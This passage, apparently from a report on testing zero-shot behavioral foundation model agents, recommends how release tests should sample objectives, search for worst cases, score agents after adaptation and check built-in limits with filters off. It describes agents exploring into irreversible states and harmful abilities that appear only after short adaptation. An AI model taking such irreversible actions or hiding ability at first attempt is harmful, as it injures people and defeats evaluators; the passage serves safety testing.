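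In *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models*, Bagot, Lefort and Matignon (2026) tested a similar method on a 9 × 9 grid with ten random task vectors. The agent could carry out the best policy after observing about 100 to 150 noisy rewards. The grid has only 81 states, so the advantage here is convenience rather than a saving in data. The method also fails if the features can't express the reward.

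These methods create two difficulties for testers. First, the agent passes through many task vectors before it settles on one, so checking only the final vector misses its earlier behaviour. Second, optimism about unknown rewards leads the agent towards states whose rewards it doesn't know. In the three-state world, an agent that has not yet seen the reward of s2 may go there to find out, and it can't come back. Rupf and colleagues' theorem holds despite such mistakes because every episode starts afresh, but a home robot that injures a person can't undo the injury by starting a new episode.

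### What a release test should report

No standard release test for zero-shot agents seems to exist, but the evidence indicates that one should report how testers drew the objectives, how many they ran, which starting states they used, and how many objectives were far from the reward prior, so that readers can work out what the results rule out. After n random tests without an incident, the true incident rate could still be about 3/n, which is more than 6% for 45 tests. Testers should also run each reward function several times, since task inference can vary.

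Testers should report the worst results as well as the average, and explain how they searched for the worst ones. Finding no collisions in 1,000 candidates is much weaker evidence of safety than finding none after a long search that kept moving towards more dangerous candidates. Predictions from F and B can help choose the candidates, but testers should run the worst of them in a simulator that includes the hazard.

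Testers should score an agent's ability at the first attempt and again after adaptation, for example after 20 and 200 episodes. This matters most for harmful objectives, because an agent that fails at the first attempt may succeed after a short search. Testers who stop at the first attempt would record that agent as harmless.

Finally, testers should measure how well each built-in limit holds under the worst task vectors they found, including vectors outside the range used in training. For BFM-Zero's penalties, they could count how often the robot reaches a joint limit under each vector and report the highest count. If developers plan to publish the weights, testers should repeat the search with every external filter switched off, since anyone who downloads the model can run it without those filters.
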